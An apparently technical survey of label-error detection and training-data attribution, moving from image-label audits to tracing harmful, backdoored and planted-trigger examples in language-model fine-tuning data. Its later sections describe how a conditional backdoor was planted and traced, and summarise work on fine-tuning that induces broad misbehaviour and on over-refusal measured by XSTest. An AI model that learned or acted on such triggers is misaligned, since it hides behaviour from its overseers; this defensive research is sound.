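A realistic value for r is 0.73, the median share of wrong labels for which Li and colleagues' audit proposed the true class. The share ranged from 39% to 93% across 19 settings. At the median, relabeling every flagged example reduces the number of errors only if precision is above 58%. Even if every replacement for a wrong label were correct, precision would have to exceed 50%. Confident learning's flags on the web-labeled food photographs had a precision of 46%, so relabeling all of them would have increased the number of errors.

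Good automatic relabeling therefore changes a label only when the evidence is strong. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a model of the clean data with a model of how the labels became corrupted. On a noisy version of AG News, a collection of news articles, correcting labels this way raised a classifier's accuracy from about 71% to 75.5%. Neither model would help much with an example whose true class can't be inferred from the data.

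### When removal helps

Removal requires no new labels, so it is the easiest repair to automate and test. Li and colleagues compared three ways to choose what to remove in 11 image settings. Average test accuracy was 90.2% after removal by the audit, 90.3% after removal by confident learning, and 85.8% after removal of the examples with the highest final loss. The share of removed examples that were mislabeled was 94% for the audit, 85% for confident learning, and 75% for highest final loss. The extra correct examples that confident learning discarded did no visible harm, probably because many similar images remained. When all the labels were clean, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the data and changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

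Srikanth and colleagues looked at two datasets with real label errors. In CheXpert, a program labeled each chest X-ray for 14 findings by reading the radiologist's report. METER-ML has satellite images of facilities that emit methane, with labels from public records that are sometimes out of date. Experts had verified the validation and test labels in both datasets.

An X-ray with 14 labels can have one wrong label and 13 correct ones. Removing whole images whose overall label quality looked poor worked badly. Removing only the suspect labels worked better, and choosing the strategy and the number of removals separately for each finding worked best. The gains were largest with about 4,000 to 20,000 training images. When models were trained on 5% of METER-ML, removal raised the AUROC for landfills by 6 points. With 5% of CheXpert, it raised the AUROC for an enlarged heart by 3.3 points but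 lowered the one for edema, or fluid in the lungs, by 0.5. With the full datasets, the gains and losses were small. Removal appeared to harm detection of consolidation, another lung finding, at every training set size from 25% up.

These gains also depended on verified labels, because the researchers used the validation set to choose which data to remove. George and colleagues' objection applies here, since the same expert labels might have been more useful as training data.

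*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found no benefit from removing suspected mislabeled apps from the training data of a classifier that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's store. Every removal setting left the AUROC at or below its starting value of about 0.79. Removing only the apps on which the detection methods agreed lowered it by 0.0003, while removing every app that any of them flagged lowered it by 0.023. The researchers believe that the flagged apps included difficult cases that the classifier needs to separate the classes. They also point out that the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, which can hide an improvement. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require verified test labels.

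### Where to stop

For inspection, the cutoff usually depends on how much time the reviewer has. It helps to check a few hundred random examples first to estimate the overall error rate. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. The reviewer can then compare that rate with the error rate in each new batch from the ranking. Once a batch's error rate is no higher than the random sample's, the ranking is no longer useful.

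Pickler and colleagues' benchmark has the reviewer check as many examples as there are errors. The error rate after correction is the original rate times the share of errors missed. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the signal misses 7% of those errors, 1.4% of the labels remain wrong. A developer has to estimate the original rate to use this rule, and a random sample will often give a better estimate than the detector.

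Removing examples automatically requires a cutoff. Confident learning sets it by estimating how many labels are wrong, and AUM sets it using examples assigned to an invented class, but both methods make assumptions about label errors that may not hold in real data. On EuroSAT, the relative error in the estimated share of wrong labels averaged 24% for confident learning and 51% for AUM. Trying several cutoffs and comparing the resulting models on validation data avoids these assumptions, as long as the validation labels are clean.

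### Computing costs

The table compares the costs of the main signals, assuming that the developer trains one model on the data anyway.

| Signal | Extra training | Work per example | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the final model | None | One forward pass | Nothing extra |
| AUM or mean confidence | None for the ranking | Almost none | A running total |
| Last-layer self-influence | None | One forward pass per checkpoint | Checkpoints |
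| TracIn with all layers | None | One gradient per checkpoint | Checkpoints |
| Influence function | None | One gradient, plus an inverse-Hessian product | The curvature approximation |
| Confident learning | Often four to ten models | One forward pass | Predicted probabilities |
| Vote among neighbors | None with a pretrained network | One forward pass and a search | Feature vectors |
| AGRA | None | A separate gradient at each training step that uses the example | Nothing extra |
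| Label-swap audit | None | At least two gradients | An average gradient pattern per class |

Using the invented class to find AUM's cutoff adds about one full training run. Confident learning can use predictions from the ordinary training run instead of predictions from extra models. Pickler and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using models that hadn't seen the example being scored, and they preferred the single run for most methods other than confident learning.

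Checkpoints of a small classifier take little space, but one checkpoint of a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, and five take 70. Gradients also take longer to compute for larger models. Auditing 5,000 articles took Li and colleagues 30 seconds with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, but 16 minutes with the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3. At that speed, auditing all 50,000 training articles would take about 160 minutes, longer than the 129 minutes it took to fine-tune the model.

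Reviewing examples by hand can easily take longer than computing their scores. At ten seconds an image, checking a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set takes 28 hours, so a few extra hours on a GPU are worth it if they noticeably improve the order in which images are reviewed.

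## Finding harmful examples in language-model training data

Text takes longer to review than photographs, and a reviewer may not know what to look for. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of prompts paired with responses. A response can have hundreds of tokens and many acceptable versions, so developers usually search for the examples that cause a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, rather than for wrong labels.

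The gradients are also much larger. One gradient takes as much space as a checkpoint, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients of 5,000 examples would fill 70 terabytes. Most of the studies below fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, so they need only the gradients of those matrices. Other studies compress the gradients with a random projection or use only some layers.

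### Text length

The loss on a text is usually the average of the losses on its T tokens,

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(token t | the tokens before it),

so its gradient is the average of T token gradients. Some methods use the sum instead, and some rescale every gradient to the same length. These choices can change the ranking a lot.

Suppose the gradient for a bad response has length 1. In each of two training texts, one token has the same gradient, and the other tokens have gradients of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other. The summed gradient of a text with T tokens then has length √T.

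| | 4-token text | 400-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, sum | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient length, average | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Dot product with the bad response, sum | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product with the bad response, average | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Cosine similarity to the bad response | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Ranking by gradient norm, as TracIn's self-influence does, puts the long text first if token gradients are summed and the short text first if they are averaged. Dot products of summed gradients give the two texts equal scores in this example, but real token gradients overlap by chance, and a long text has more of these overlaps. Cosine similarity is the same for sums and averages, but it still scores the short text ten times higher.

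Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw this effect in models trained on Wikipedia. When they searched for the sentences that had taught a model a fact, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to rescaling the gradients, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

### From a bad response to the examples behind it

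The usual search has four steps:

1. Find a prompt to which the model gives a bad response.
2. Choose a behavior measure, usually the average loss on the tokens of that response.
3. Estimate the influence of every training example on this measure.
4. Inspect the examples with the highest scores, or remove them and retrain to see whether the behavior goes away.

When influence is measured on a bad response instead of a trusted set, its sign has the opposite meaning. A training example with positive influence lowers the loss, which is good for a trusted example but makes a bad response more likely.

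*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied them to models no larger than vision transformers with 300 million. The paper made it possible to search for influential training examples at this scale, but it didn't establish that the top-ranked examples were responsible for the model's behavior.

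*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of its tests. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) reports that the tasks included finding harmful data, training examples of a given class, and backdoors, which are examples that teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The methods were LiSSA, DataInf (an approximation of the inverse Hessian designed for LoRA), and a version without the Hessian.

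Li and colleagues give three explanations. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate for such large models, fine-tuning may stop before the model converges, and a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior. The first two also apply to image classifiers, where influence functions still find many random label errors. The third is more specific to text. If a 200-token response changes from "do not mix these" to "do mix these", its meaning reverses, but the average loss may hardly change.

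### Hidden states instead of parameters

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, proposes an alternative called representation gradient tracing. The method uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. A hidden state has only a few thousand entries, and its gradient shows how it would have to change to make the response more likely.

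The method describes each example with two vectors joined end to end:

h(z) = (hidden state of the last prompt token, loss gradient for the first response token),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the hidden state, not the parameters. The first vector summarizes the prompt, and the second reflects how the response should begin. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its h and that of the bad response. To choose a layer, the method compares the hidden states of neighboring layers on a small set of examples and picks the point where they differ most. It can also score individual tokens in a training example without computing more gradients.

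The researchers mixed a small number of bad examples into ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of precision across the models when a reviewer checks the top 250 examples. LESS is a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.10–0.23 | 0.04–0.06 |
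| TracIn | 0.13–0.21 | 0.05–0.07 |
| LESS | 0.24–0.29 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Representation gradient tracing | 0.97–0.99 | 1.00 |

The older methods' precision of about 0.05 on backdoors is probably no better than chance, which would give 0.05 if 250 of the 5,000 examples were bad. For harmful data, LESS did better at the top of its ranking, where 90% to 98% of the first ten examples were harmful.

These results are nearly perfect, but the task may be easy. Requests for harmful help differ in subject from ordinary instructions, so prompt similarity alone could separate them. The main comparison doesn't include plain similarity between hidden states, so it doesn't show how much the gradient contributes. The cosine also sums the two dot products, so if the gradients are much shorter than the hidden states, the score is close to plain prompt similarity.

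### Which layers to use

Vitel and Chhabra kept parameter gradients but changed which layers they came from. Earlier work by Yeh and colleagues had recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors. In other layers, they argued, the gradients of different examples mostly cancel, so the parameters hardly move even though each example's gradient is large. Influence computed from those parameters would then be mostly noise. Their measure of cancellation is

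C = (sum of the sizes of the examples' gradients)/(size of the parameter change).

To test this, Vitel and Chhabra added noise to eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging sentiment or whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned four models, the largest being Mistral 7B, and estimated each training example's influence on a validation set separately for each group of layers. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence and retrained, using ten random seeds. Cancellation didn't reliably predict which layers worked well, and the attention layers in the middle of the network worked better than the first layer.

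They also changed how they combine scores across layers. Averaging lets a layer with large gradients outweigh the rest. In this illustration, four training examples each get a score from three layers, and a low score marks an example as suspect.

| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Sum of ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | 10 | 2.3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 30 | 11.3 | 10 | 1 |
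| C | 2 | 1 | −10 | −2.3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 20 | 8.3 | 10 | 0 |

The average makes C the most suspect because of layer 3 alone. The rank method ranks the examples in each layer from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks, which makes A the most suspect. The vote method gives k votes to the lowest example in each layer, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero, where k is the number of examples to remove (two in the table). It ignores differences among examples that are not among the k lowest in any layer. Both methods also treat each validation example separately and skip those the model gets wrong. They often led to better models than averaging did.

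Vitel and Chhabra point out that the negative results came from averages over all layers, so a better choice of layers might have improved them. That is plausible, but their own tests don't settle it because they used GLUE tasks, which have a short label or score for each example and so avoid most of the difficulties of long responses.

### Choosing what to measure

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues changed the behavior measure instead when they extended their tests on image labels to language models. They used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with answer choices and written explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 unchanged examples, 500 with a wrong answer and 500 with an explanation taken from another question. In one altered example, the explanation correctly says that a car key is about 2 inches long, but the final answer is "2 feet". *Explaining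 undesirable model behavior* points out that the reverse also happens in real data, where machine-written reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right.

The best measure depended on which part of the response was wrong. For finding wrong answers, the logit or margin of the answer token gave an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, where chance is 0.10. For finding wrong explanations, gradient products from the final model reached 0.60 with the explanation loss but 0.24 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response found wrong explanations better than wrong answers, probably because the answer is a single token, which contributes only 1/40 of the average loss in a 40-token response.

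A second experiment planted a behavior that depended on two conditions. The training response gave a wrong answer when a question belonged to a "Review Set" and had a note about a "calibration protocol". Another 500 examples had the same note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and had correct answers, so a method that only looks for the note would flag both groups. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of the test questions that met both conditions and still answered about 94% of the others correctly.

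The table gives the AUPRC for finding the 500 planted examples among 5,000.

| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradients | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

With the response loss, TracIn's result also varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.22). No other method did well with any measure, so choosing the right measure isn't enough by itself. One possible reason TracIn did well is that some of its checkpoints came from before the model had memorized the planted examples.

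Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of examples in TracIn's answer-logit ranking and retrained the model. The rate of the planted behavior fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, nearly the same as the 5.0% after removing every planted example. The removed examples included 84% of the planted ones, leaving about 80, too few for the model to learn the behavior. Removing a random 10% had no effect.

The search worked only because the researchers knew how to trigger the behavior. When they used prompts without the note, or measured the correct answer instead of the planted one, none of the four methods in the table had an AUPRC above 0.31. Results also varied by model. TracIn with the answer logit reached 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the planted behavior less well.

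Plain similarity between hidden states had an AUPRC of 0.49 on Qwen3-8B, with large differences between runs. About 21% of its top examples were harmless ones with the note, twice the share in a random selection. In the first experiment, it was no better than chance at finding wrong answers, but weighting it by the gradients of the training and test responses raised its AUPRC from 0.10 to 0.98 for wrong answers and from 0.10 to 0.51 for wrong explanations. This supports the idea behind representation gradient tracing, that hidden states are much more useful when combined with gradients. It also supports using the middle layers, because the last layer reached only 0.32 for wrong answers and 0.12 for wrong explanations.

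Some behaviors can't be measured with a single answer token. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the individual bad response with a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait, such as "evil". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, that can make a model behave badly far outside the subject of the training data. Removing the examples this method ranked highest reduced the model's "evilness", as judged by another language model, more than removing those ranked highest by the other attribution methods. Approximations that needed less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

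### How repetition and averaging hide the evidence

A pretraining collection can state the same fact in dozens of differently worded documents, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain one group of planted examples. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) imitated the pretraining case on a small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from documents they had written. One set of facts was about made-up functions that always return the same value, and the other was about rules for sorting objects into queues.

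The researchers varied N, the number of documents per fact, and measured the share of those documents that appeared in the top N results for a question about the fact. For the functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Distractors, which looked like the test question but were about something else, lowered TRAK's score to almost zero. For the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

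BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did well throughout. The function names and rule attributes were distinctive, so matching words was enough. BM25 would have less of an advantage if the documents and the question used different words, but it is a sensible first check before computing any gradients.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, averaging over a document dilutes the few tokens that state the fact. Second, the cross-entropy gradient is small for tokens the model already predicts well, and a fact it has learned consists of exactly such tokens. They compare the cross-entropy with the negative log-odds,

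−ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the token. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the negative log-odds is −1/[p(1 − p)]. Therefore

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

If p is 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is a hundredth as long. A memorized wrong label can escape detection for the same reason, but here the token is correct and the developer is looking for where the model learned it.

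The proposed remedy uses log-odds gradients and averages the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows its effect on plain gradient products for the functions, with 50 documents per fact and distractors.

| Gradient | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The dataset had 5,000 documents, so a random ranking would also score 0.01. Together, the two changes raised the score by 35 to 72 points across six methods and all versions of the dataset.

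The log-odds gradient also helped on an outside benchmark, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more of the documents the model had relied on. When the most documents were removed, accuracy fell with the log-odds gradient by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK, and by up to 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top ten tokens made much less difference on this benchmark. A developer without an answer key also has no obvious way to decide how many tokens to keep.

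### What influential examples contain

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, but Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, they also trained a model without the sentences that contain it. They looked only at test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without the pattern got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference.

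One test pair was "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, similar to a margin between two logits. The table gives the highest share of top-ten results that contained the pattern itself.

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
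| "There are" with the right quantifiers | 86% |
| Word order in questions with "which" | 51% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Most of the other top results for the grammatical patterns were still related to them. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" links the boy to a masculine word, just as "the boy hurt himself" does. An example can therefore be influential without containing what the reviewer expects. But for "himself" and "herself", BM25 found the right pattern every time, so the influence methods missed sentences that a word search would have found.

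Facts were harder to study. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the model could often answer without them. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for a fact mentioned only one part, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the results with only one part may still be correct, since a model can predict "France" just because the word is common. The results also come from one training run per model, and influence scores can change between runs. Self-influence is steadier in language tasks, but it can't connect an example to a particular response.

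K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the best method for grammar, and plain gradient similarity was the worst overall. For words like "anymore" and "himself", the ranking worked only with the subtraction. This makes the ranking less useful, because a developer who has found a bad response may not have a nearly identical good one to compare it with.

Harm can also come from a few tokens in an otherwise useful document. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens and used EK-FAC to trace toxic language. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. When they instead penalized the most toxic 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between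 a quarter and a tenth of its original level, without much loss of fluency. The same choice of tokens also worked for models with up to a billion parameters, but the test used the same text for every model, so it doesn't show whether the approach works on new data.

### How far the methods agree

A developer might want to use word overlap or hidden states instead of gradients because they take less compute. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether such substitutes work by comparing 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity according to separate embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 random training texts.

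Rank correlations were low between methods from different families and moderate within a family. Only the two embedding models agreed closely. In a small sample the researchers read, word overlap tended to match texts with the same prompt template, while gradients and embeddings grouped texts with similar structure or behavior. For example, refusals of dangerous requests appeared next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff.

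Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Plain gradient products and influence functions did well on this test, although their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. The researchers conclude that methods can agree about pairs of texts without agreeing about the full ranking.

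But the way they made the predictions suggests another explanation. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each test text. With one input and no intercept, each regression could only copy the first method's order or reverse it, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is close to zero, the two methods probably produce similar orders for some test texts and nearly opposite orders for others. A reviewer who substituted one method for the other would then sometimes start at the wrong end of the list.

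### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

The ScienceQA model had learned its planted behavior only from 500 similar examples, but ordinary behaviors usually have many sources. In the post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove several habits that OLMo, a language model with public training data, had picked up in fine-tuning. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They tried many standard attribution methods, but retraining without the examples these methods selected often had very little effect.

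One reader of Rosser and Lee's post objected that a quick replication had given different results for bold text. In the replication, removing the bold formatting from the right examples helped, and the model already used bold text in 69% of responses before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader cautioned that the replication could be wrong too. Removing fine-tuning examples can't be expected to eliminate a habit the model had before fine-tuning.

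Even successful removal may bring only a small benefit. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* used influence functions to clean a set of human judgments about which of two summaries is better. A model trained to predict these judgments became 1.5% more accurate after the removal.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether examples selected by influence were unimportant or whether removal was the wrong way to use them. They studied whether a model admits that it can't answer an unanswerable question. They used EK-FAC to rank four models' fine-tuning examples by influence on this behavior, then selected examples from both ends of the ranking, usually 2.5% of the data. They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses while keeping the prompts.

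Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed the behavior in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses to say that the question couldn't be answered made the models say this more often, and rewriting them as ordinary answers made the models say it less often. Both effects were stronger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

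Influence seems to have found prompts relevant to the behavior, even though it didn't predict the effect of changing their weight. Many of the selected prompts, from both ends of the ranking, involved unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Deleting some of these examples leaves many others that teach the same thing, as with duplicated label errors, whereas rewriting them teaches the model something new on the most relevant prompts.

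The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's average score on five safety tests, where higher is better and the unmodified model scores 0.81. "Supporting" examples have the most positive estimated influence on refusals, and "opposing" examples have the most negative.

| Change | Supporting examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
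|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Double the weight | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the supporting examples, which should have lowered it the most. Rewriting worked best on the supporting examples. Rewriting the opposing examples as compliance was no more effective on average than rewriting random ones, so the advantage came mainly from the supporting end of the ranking.

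Rewriting the supporting examples as refusals also lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusals. But rewriting the same examples as compliant responses also lowered the score to 0.25, which excessive refusals can't easily explain.
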